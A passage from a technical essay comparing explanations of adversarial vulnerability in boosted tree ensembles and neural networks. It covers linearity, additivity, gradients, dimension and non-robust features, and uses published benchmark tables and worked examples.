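Vulnerable trees don't refute the claim about neural networks either, because trees and networks could be vulnerable for different reasons. But they weaken one argument for it. If very non-linear models can be just as easy to fool, the vulnerability of networks is not in itself evidence that they are nearly linear. Trees also make a shared cause more plausible, such as ordinary training that rewards correct answers regardless of how small a change to the input would make them wrong.

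The 2016 benchmark included two logistic regressions, which are exactly linear. The trees were easier to fool than both in every norm, and all the distances compared were exact. Being non-linear therefore didn't protect the trees. However, the logistic regressions made at least six times as many test errors as the trees, so the models differed in more than linearity.

### The reply from additivity

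A defender of the linear explanation could reply that a tree ensemble is also a sum, so small changes to many features can add up even though no part of the model is linear. This is clearest for stumps, whose score F is the sum of one function Fₖ for each feature k, as in the exact formula for boosted stumps.

Let y again be the correct label, and let Dₖ(ε) be the largest drop in yFₖ that an attacker can cause by moving feature k by at most ε. Under an L-infinity budget, the lowest score the attacker can reach for the correct class is

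yF(x) − [D₁(ε) + D₂(ε) + … + D_d(ε)].

For a linear model, Dₖ(ε) is ε|wₖ| and the bracket is ε‖w‖₁. The linear argument is therefore a special case of an argument for any model that adds up separate functions of its features.

Halving a change to a feature halves its effect on a linear model, whereas a stump's output stays the same until the feature reaches the threshold and then changes by the full amount. Many features can reach their thresholds at the same time, as the hundred-stump example showed.

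Suppose three models each have 800 features and give an input a score of 2 for the correct class. One model is linear, and each of its weights has an absolute value of 0.01. The other two have one stump per feature, and crossing a stump's threshold lowers the score by 0.01. The table shows how far the score drops when an attacker moves every feature by ε in the most damaging direction.

| Model | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 | ε = 0.60 | Decision flips at about |
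|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 | 0.25 |
| Stumps, thresholds 0.05 away | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Stumps, thresholds 0.50 away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |

All three models add up the effects of 800 features, but one ensemble of stumps is five times as easy to fool as the linear model and the other is half as easy. Addition explains how individually harmless changes can together flip a decision. For stumps, the positions of the thresholds determine how large those changes must be.

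A defender of the linear explanation could also question whether trees are as non-linear as they look. If a feature has 100 thresholds spaced 0.01 apart, and crossing each one raises the score by 0.01, then increasing the feature by 0.10 crosses about ten thresholds and raises the score by about 0.10, as a straight line with a slope of 1 would. The ensemble is then flat between thresholds but almost linear over larger changes.

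That description doesn't fit the ordinary boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained on handwritten digits. Most of the trees' thresholds lie very close to 0 or 1, the values that most pixels have. A slight change to a pixel can cross many of its thresholds and shift the output abruptly, while changing the pixel further adds little.

The results in other norms also limit the reply. Under L-infinity, an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, but under L1 the sizes of all the changes must add up to at most ε. An L1 attack can therefore move a linear score by at most ε times the largest absolute weight, which doesn't grow with the number of features. Under L2, the maximum for n weights of equal size m is εm√n, which grows only with the square root of the number of features. If trees were unusually easy to fool only because changes add up across features, we would expect them to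 stand out mainly under L-infinity.

The tree models were instead the easiest to fool in all four norms. Small L1 distances mean that an attacker can cross enough thresholds with a small total change to the input, so the thresholds must lie close to the inputs. L0 counts the changed pixels and ignores how far each one moves, so small L0 distances mean that the decision depends heavily on a few pixels.

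### Are stumps easier to fool than deeper trees?

If addition across features were the main cause of fragility, stumps should be the most fragile tree ensembles, because they only add up the effects of single features. In deeper trees, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Andriushchenko and Hein tested ordinary boosted trees of several depths at the same budgets as before. The table shows the robust test error, with the ordinary test error in parentheses.

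| Task | Stumps | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98.5% (2.9%) | 81.0% (1.5%) | 81.0% (0.7%) | 84.7% (0.7%) |
| Diabetes | 54.5% (24.7%) | 44.8% (22.7%) | 55.2% (22.7%) | 83.1% (22.1%) |
| Non-coding RNA (cod-rna) | 42.8% (4.7%) | 37.0% (3.9%) | 41.6% (3.4%) | 49.0% (3.2%) |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 85.4% (0.5%) | 88.5% (0.1%) | 90.7% (0.1%) | 92.6% (0.4%) |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 99.9% (1.7%) | 100% (0.7%) | 89.6% (0.4%) | 95.1% (0.4%) |
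| Sandal or sneaker | 100% (2.4%) | 100% (1.6%) | 99.8% (1.7%) | 99.9% (1.8%) |
| Traffic sign: 100 limit or roadworks | 9.9% (1.1%) | 13.4% (5.1%) | 6.0% (0.9%) | 19.7% (8.7%) |
| Traffic sign: 30 or 70 limit | 53.7% (11.3%) | 29.4% (17.0%) | 31.4% (14.2%) | 40.0% (15.4%) |

The exact robust error for depth 4 on cod-rna is probably 41.6%, not the 37.6% given in Andriushchenko and Hein's main comparison. Their more detailed results list 41.6% as the exact error and 37.6% as the error an attack achieved.

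Stumps have a higher robust error than depth-4 trees on six of the eight tasks, as the additive account predicts. But they also make more ordinary errors on most of those tasks. If we count only the errors the attack adds, stumps are clearly worse on four tasks, about equal on cod-rna, and slightly better on the other three. Stumps have a higher robust error than depth-8 trees on only four tasks, even before we subtract ordinary errors.

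Trees of depth 8 have a higher robust error than trees of depth 4 on all eight tasks, although the difference is tiny for sandals and sneakers. This contradicts the additive account, which also predicts that the error should keep falling as trees get deeper.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of addition. Andriushchenko and Hein allowed up to 300 stumps (300 splits), 300 trees of depth 2 (900 splits), 150 of depth 4 (2,250 splits) and 75 of depth 8 (19,125 splits). The deepest models may be fragile because they have many more thresholds near each input. Deeper models also still add up the outputs of their trees. The results give little support to addition as the main cause, but it could contribute.

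Robust training provides stronger evidence because it can change the thresholds while keeping the model a sum of stumps. On handwritten 1s and 5s, robust training produced an ensemble of 274 stumps with a robust error of 3.6%, compared with 85.4% for ordinary stumps. A purely additive model with hundreds of parts can therefore be hard to fool.

The medical datasets fit the additive account better. Andriushchenko and Hein chose the number of stumps that gave the lowest robust error on validation data, which was two for breast cancer and one for diabetes. These models therefore had almost nothing to add up. More stumps might have made them easier to fool, but both datasets are small, so the choice could partly reflect chance.

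An exact search could directly measure how much addition across features contributes to a model's vulnerability. For each input, it would find the L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example that changes at most one feature, then at most two, five, ten and so on. If the distance hardly shrank as the limit rose, addition would matter little for that model. The integer program for tree ensembles would need only one more linear constraint to do this.

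### The resistant RBF machine

One result in the 2016 benchmark favours the linear explanation. The RBF support vector machine, which classifies images by their similarity to training images, appeared to be the hardest model to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues note that this agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier tests of a related model, the RBF network. At ε = 0.25, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, compared with 99.9% for a linear classifier.

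Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" because their confidence drops when they are wrong. The network still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. This would help a user who can reject uncertain answers, but not one who needs a decision for every input.

The 2016 result is also uncertain, because the benchmark found only upper bounds on the support vector machine's distances.

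Even if we accept the ranking, the RBF machine and the trees are non-linear in different ways. For two images at a distance r, the machine's similarity score is exp(−0.04r²). The slope of this curve is never steeper than 0.172, so moving an image by an L2 distance of 0.1 changes its similarity to any training image by less than 0.02. A tree's output can jump by its full range over an arbitrarily small distance. A smooth curve that levels off can protect a model, but jumps close to the data make it easier to attack. Vulnerability depends on how far the score can fall within the attacker's budget compared with its lead, and two non-linear models can differ greatly in this.

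How a model is trained can also reverse the ranking. After adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues' boosted trees were harder to fool than the RBF machine under L0, although they were still a sum of step functions.

### Linear models without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenged the claim that linearity is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, which vulnerable trees do not refute. They pointed out that adding features increases the original score w·x as well as the change w·η. If the new features resemble the old ones, both grow at the same rate, and the attacker gains nothing.

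They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many features. A linear classifier misclassified 2.7% of the test images at both sizes. The attack needed an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to fool it on 99% of the test images. Spread evenly over the pixels, these are changes of about 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the extra pixels made the classifier hardly any easier to fool.

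Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and give all 5,000 pixels on the right about the same weight. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

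The linear argument leaves out that a linear model with many features is easy to fool when their contributions largely cancel, but not when they agree. Suppose each pixel on the right adds 0.5 to the correct class's lead if it favours that class and subtracts 0.5 if it favours the other. When all 5,000 pixels agree, the lead is 2,500. An attacker who changes each pixel by ε can lower the lead by 5,000ε, so flipping the decision takes a change of 0.5 per pixel. If only 52% of the pixels favoured the correct class, the lead would be 100, and a change of 0.02 per pixel would be enough.

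Tanay and Griffin also argue that linear models on digits and deep networks on photographs have different kinds of adversarial example. The changes that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool a deep network on photographs are nearly invisible and look like noise. Both the model and the type of image differ in this comparison, so it can't show which causes the difference.

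As an alternative, they propose that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary passes close to the data. If a flat boundary tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary, it still separates the classes well but comes very close to individual examples. Ordinary tree training can similarly put a threshold just beside the training examples. A nearby boundary makes a model easy to fool almost by definition, so the substance of the proposal is its explanation of how training moves the boundary there.

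### How linear are neural networks around an image?

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method to find every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. They applied it to the line from an image to an adversarial example made with the fast gradient sign method. If the network were linear over that distance, the line would stay within one region.

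On handwritten digits, the paths to adversarial examples crossed many linear pieces, more than random paths of the same length did, with a median ratio of 1.36. The ratio was below 1 for about a quarter of the images. Along the paths to adversarial examples, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

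These results rule out exact linearity, but the attack can succeed without it if the score for the correct class keeps falling along the chosen direction, even while the gradient changes in other directions. A few images with gradients close to zero could account for much of the 250% average, because dividing even a small difference by a very small gradient produces a large percentage. One gradient step fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of digits, so the first gradient often remains useful over the whole distance.

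Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary networks, so they were closer to linear. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether being closer to linear makes the networks robust or merely accompanies robustness. Under the original formula, a model can be both linear and robust, since a linear score changes by at most ε‖w‖₁, which is small if the weights are small compared with the score's lead.

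## What do vulnerable trees say about explanations based on gradients, dimension and features?

Tree ensembles can be easy to fool even though their input gradients are zero almost everywhere, and even when the data have only eight features. So neither large gradients nor high dimension is necessary for adversarial examples, though both may still matter in neural networks. Explanations based on fragile features or on a training objective that ignores distance fit trees better but are harder to test.

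### Large input gradients

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace the vulnerability of networks to the slope of the loss J. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For small ε, the loss then rises by about

ε‖∂J/∂x‖₁,

which is the budget times the sum of the absolute slopes. In experiments on networks, they found a one-to-one relationship between the average size of the gradient and vulnerability. They conclude that an essential part of the vulnerability comes from effects that the slope at the original input already reveals.

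For a tree ensemble, the formula gives zero at almost every input, whatever the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a differentiable classifier, but argue that explaining smooth models is still important because attackers have broken networks with masked gradients by following the gradients of a smooth approximation. Castiglione and colleagues' attack smooths trees too, but the slope then depends on the amount of smoothing while the original tree's adversarial distances stay the same, so the slope can't explain those distances.

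A related explanation uses Lipschitz constants. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance moved. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a local version two years before their paper on boosted trees. Suppose a classifier prefers class c to class j by a lead of m, and the difference between the two scores has a slope of at most s anywhere within a distance R of the input. Then no change smaller than

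min(m/s, R)

can make class j overtake class c. With a lead of 2, a maximum slope of 10 and R = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 0.2.

The proof adds up the slopes along the path from the original input to the altered one, so it requires a function without jumps. If we ignored this and used a tree's slope of zero, the formula would certify every input at any distance. Guarantees that divide the lead by a global Lipschitz constant K, such as the one in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), instead certify nothing for trees, because no finite K covers a jump.

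These measures also can't distinguish fragile trees from robust ones. The ordinary and the robustly trained trees for handwritten 2s and 6s both have zero gradients almost everywhere and no finite Lipschitz constant, but the robustly trained ones are far harder to fool. Hein and Andriushchenko had warned in 2017 that a global Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because the ideal robust classifier would be roughly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an example with two training points of different classes and a boundary halfway between them. The slope at the boundary is infinite, but each point must move half the distance to the other before its label changes.

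### The same claim at a finite distance

The explanation can be restated without derivatives. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a score F L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every x′ within distance r.

This definition works for step functions. In the hundred-stump model, the input with 60 features at 0.52 and 40 at 0.05 has a score of 0.20. The smallest valid L is zero up to a radius r of 0.02. Just beyond that radius, 60 stumps can change their votes and lower the score by 1.20, so L jumps to about 60. For the input with 51 features at 0.95 and 49 at 0.05, L stays at zero until r reaches 0.45 and then rises only to about 2. These values of L match the adversarial distances, even though the second input has a much smaller score.

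But the restated claim is close to being true by definition. Let D(x, ε) be the largest drop in yF(x) that an attacker can cause within a distance of ε. The attacker can flip a correct decision exactly when D(x, ε) is at least yF(x). This holds for trees, networks and any other classifier that decides by the sign of a score. The claim helps diagnose whether an input is vulnerable because yF(x) is small to begin with or because an attacker can reduce it sharply. It doesn't explain why training produces models whose scores can fall so far.

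The original claim by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is more informative, because it predicts D(x, ε) from the slope at x, and experiments could have disproved that prediction. If the prediction is right for networks, the claim describes how their adversarial examples arise. It doesn't apply to trees, where the drop depends on the positions of the thresholds and the sizes of the jumps.

### High dimension

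Some explanations based on high dimension concern the data. If examples spread evenly across many dimensions, as they do on the surfaces of nested spheres, robust classification becomes harder for every model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues doubt that this applies to images, because pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution increases. They look for the cause in the classifier instead.

Their argument starts with how people initialise networks. To keep signals at a stable size from layer to layer, the initial weights of a unit with d inputs usually have a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√d. An L-infinity attack adds up the effects of all d inputs, which gives

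ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

This effect is about 14 times larger for a colour photograph with 150,528 values than for a digit image with 784. Under the original linear argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, which kept the average weight fixed, it would be 192 times larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for a wide range of untrained networks. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training, but strong regularisation weakened and eventually removed it.

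Tree building doesn't start from random weights, so this derivation has no counterpart for trees. A stump that splits on one pixel at 0.02 is easy to fool when that pixel is black, even though it depends on only one dimension. High dimension could still make trees more vulnerable by giving an attacker more thresholds to cross. Zhang and colleagues published exact distances for boosted trees on nine datasets, and the rank correlation between the number of features and the distance is about −0.4. A negative correlation fits this explanation, but one of this size could easily be chance with only nine datasets. Distances can also vary widely when the number of features stays the same. Both digit tasks use 784 pixels, but the average distance is 0.065 for 2s and 6s and 0.014 for all ten digits.

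The small distances on low-dimensional data are more informative. The diabetes and cod-rna datasets have eight features each, and Chen and colleagues found exact average distances of 0.047 and 0.034 for ordinary boosted trees on them. Both are smaller than the 0.064 they found for 2s and 6s.

Overlap between the classes could also explain this, especially on diabetes, where ordinary trees misclassify 22.7% of the test patients. But if one classifier achieves a certain robust error on a test set, overlap doesn't prevent others from doing as well at the same budget. Andriushchenko and Hein achieved 35.7% on diabetes with robust training, compared with 55.2% for ordinary trees, so at least 30 of the ordinary model's 85 robust errors were avoidable. On cod-rna, robust training lowered the robust error from at least 37.6% to 21.3%, so more than two fifths of it was avoidable. Overlap may account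 for much of the remaining error, but ordinary trees are more fragile than they have to be on these datasets, which have eight features each.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature whose average can fall below zero under attack is a non-robust feature.

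Two experiments on images support the argument. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that preserved only the features used by an adversarially trained network. They started from unrelated images and adjusted them until the activations in that network's last hidden layer matched those for the original images. A new network given ordinary training on the adjusted images had good accuracy with and without an attack. In the second experiment, they altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and labelled it with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A network trained on these images still had good accuracy on ordinary test images, so the small changes must have contained patterns that predict real labels.

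Chen and colleagues apply the idea to trees without repeating these experiments. In their ten-point example, they call the feature with the 80% split non-robust and the feature with the 70% split robust. But under the formal definition, the feature is the yes-or-no function the split computes, so the same pixel can provide a robust feature at one threshold and a non-robust one at another.

The earlier example shows this. It has 50 black pixels from 2s, 47 white pixels from 6s and three very dark pixels from 6s, and the attacker can change a pixel's value by up to 0.3.

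| Threshold | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Average of y·f, no attack | Average of y·f under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 100 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 1.00 | −0.06 |

The split at 0.02 meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature. But the two splits disagree only on pixel values from 0.02 up to 0.50, and only three of the 100 images have such a value. The split at 0.02 is useful almost entirely because it separates black from white, which is a robust difference, and it is fragile because of how it treats shades that the data rarely contain.

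Ilyas and colleagues recognise that their definition allows this kind of mixture, in which a robust pattern makes the feature useful and something useless makes it fragile. They argue that their second experiment rules it out for the networks they studied, because a network trained on useless changes would have failed on real test images. For trees, it is an open question whether a "non-robust feature" is a pattern that exists only in small differences between inputs or just a badly placed threshold in a good feature.

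If trees rely on fragile information that nothing else can replace, making them robust should make them less accurate. On 2s and 6s, robust training hardly raised the ordinary test error, so the trees could easily do without whatever made them fragile. On cod-rna, the error about doubled, which fits a loss of useful but fragile information better, although an imperfect training method could have the same effect. Even where accuracy hardly fell, the original trees may have relied on fragile features, since the data may also contain robust ones that predict the label equally well.

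The feature explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between models, because two models trained on similar data learn some of the same fragile features. The results for trees are mixed. On the phishing data of Djilani and colleagues, examples made for XGBoost fooled the random forest much less often than a direct attack did, so much of the forest's weakness seems to depend on where its own thresholds happened to fall. But on the loan data, examples made for a neural network fooled the forest more often than a direct attack did, so the two models probably shared some fragile features.

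### Classes that are far apart

If images of different classes were always close together, no model could classify them robustly. Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance from each test image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.812 for handwritten digits and 0.220 for CIFAR-10. Between training images of different classes, the smallest distances were 0.737 and 0.212. All of these are more than twice the usual perturbation budgets of 0.3 for digits and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, so perturbing both images in any of these pairs within the budget can't make them identical.

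They also proved that data like these allow a classifier to be accurate and robust at the same time. Suppose inputs of two classes are always at least 2r apart, and let X⁺ and X⁻ be the sets of all possible inputs in each class. The score is

F(x) = [d(x, X⁻) − d(x, X⁺)] / 2r,

where d is the distance to the nearest member of a set. For a positive input, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2r, so F is at least 1. A change smaller than r alters each distance by less than r and F by less than 1, so the sign stays the same. The same argument works for negative inputs.

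Using this formula requires knowing every possible member of each class, so the proof shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to learn one. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. Still, the robust trees' errors of 12.5% on digits and 74.7% on CIFAR-10 don't come from images of different classes lying too close together.

Splitting on one feature at a time doesn't prevent a tree from being robust on separated data either. Under an L-infinity budget, the allowed changes to an image form a box, and a tree can split along the sides of a box. If the boxes around images of different classes don't overlap, a large enough tree can label every training image's box correctly, though the size it needs may be a problem. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) proves upper and lower bounds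 on that size, with a tighter bound for data that a linear classifier can separate. It also gives a tree-building algorithm with guarantees on both robustness and accuracy.

Separation alone doesn't make an ordinary tree robust. An L-infinity distance of 0.737 means that at least one pixel differs by that much, while the other pixels may hardly differ. Ordinary training can split on a pixel that hardly differs, as when it separates black pixels from very dark ones at a threshold of 0.02.

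Collecting more data may not help either. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) studies which methods, as the training set grows, approach the most robust classifier possible without losing accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers do so if the number of neighbours increases fast enough, and so do some kernel methods, which weight training examples by similarity. But the paper constructs a case in which histogram classifiers don't, however much data they have. A histogram classifier divides the input space into cells and predicts the most common class in each, so its output is piecewise constant, like a tree's. Trees choose their cells differently, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that robustness can depend on the learning rule even with unlimited data.

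Changing the data is another way to test the role of nearby classes. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues remove training examples until the remaining classes are well separated, then train a model as usual. They report that this method, adversarial pruning, matches or beats earlier defences for classifiers such as nearest neighbours, trees and forests. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves guarantees for nearest neighbours and related classifiers that use the method, which hold as the training set grows. Close examples with different labels therefore probably make some ordinary models more vulnerable. Pruning doesn't solve the whole problem for trees, because examples that are far apart overall can still be close in the one feature that a split uses.

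### A training objective that ignores distance

If trees are fragile because ordinary training doesn't reward distance from the decision boundary, changing the objective should make the same kind of model much harder to fool. Andriushchenko and Hein provide the best test. They trained boosted trees of depth 4 with an ordinary objective and a robust one on eight tasks, using the same budget for both models on each task.

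| Task | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, robust training | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 90.7% | 1.3% | 99% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 89.6% | 3.8% | 96% |
| Sandal or sneaker | 99.8% | 8.0% | 92% |
| Breast cancer | 81.0% | 6.6% | 92% |
| Non-coding RNA (cod-rna) | 37.6% | 21.3% | 43% |
| Diabetes | 55.2% | 35.7% | 35% |
| Traffic sign: 30 or 70 limit | 31.4% | 20.9% | 33% |
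| Traffic sign: 100 limit or roadworks | 6.0% | 4.7% | 22% |

Robust training removed more than 90% of the robust error on the first four tasks and between a fifth and a half on the others. On diabetes and the speed limits, a large part of the error was there before any attack, which leaves less for robust training to remove. These reductions can't come from gradients, the number of features or the test data, because those are the same with and without robust training.

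But the success of robust training doesn't reveal why ordinary trees are fragile. Robust training directly minimises a bound on the error that the test measures, so it could reduce that error whatever the cause. Its success does rule out the data and the limits of depth-4 trees as the cause of most of the error on the first four tasks.

The objective also can't be the whole explanation, since ignoring distance doesn't in itself push thresholds towards the data. The ordinary digit trees probably have so many thresholds near 0 and 1 because a few images have intermediate shades, like the three dark pixels in the example. If so, the fragility comes from the data and the objective together, because unusual examples make a risky threshold slightly more accurate and the objective doesn't account for the risk.

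### Does a shared weakness have a shared cause?

Something similar may happen in networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept training networks after the training loss had reached its minimum. Test accuracy sometimes improved, but the networks became much less robust, and the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients. In both families, then, training for a little more accuracy on unaltered data can bring many inputs closer to a wrong decision. In networks this happens through larger gradients, and in trees through added thresholds near the data.

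Some proposed causes can apply only to networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes one such cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features share units and can interfere with one another. The trees discussed here compare raw inputs with thresholds and have no such units, so superposition could explain adversarial examples only in networks.

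Other causes may be specific to certain trees. The fragility that Hsu and colleagues proved for short rule lists comes from the shape of the lists, so changing the training objective can't remove it. Networks can also remain vulnerable when trained with a robust objective. Yang and colleagues found that several robust training methods produced networks that did much better under attack on training images than on test images, so some of their remaining weakness comes from poor generalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, narrowed the gap for two of the methods.

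Adversarial pruning could help separate causes shared by trees and networks from causes specific to one family, because it changes only the training data, not the model or its objective. Researchers could train boosted trees and a network on the same table before and after pruning, and measure the robustness of both with attacks and certificates. If both became much harder to fool, close pairs of examples with different labels, which pruning removes, would be a likely shared cause. If only one did, much of the two families' vulnerability would probably have different causes.
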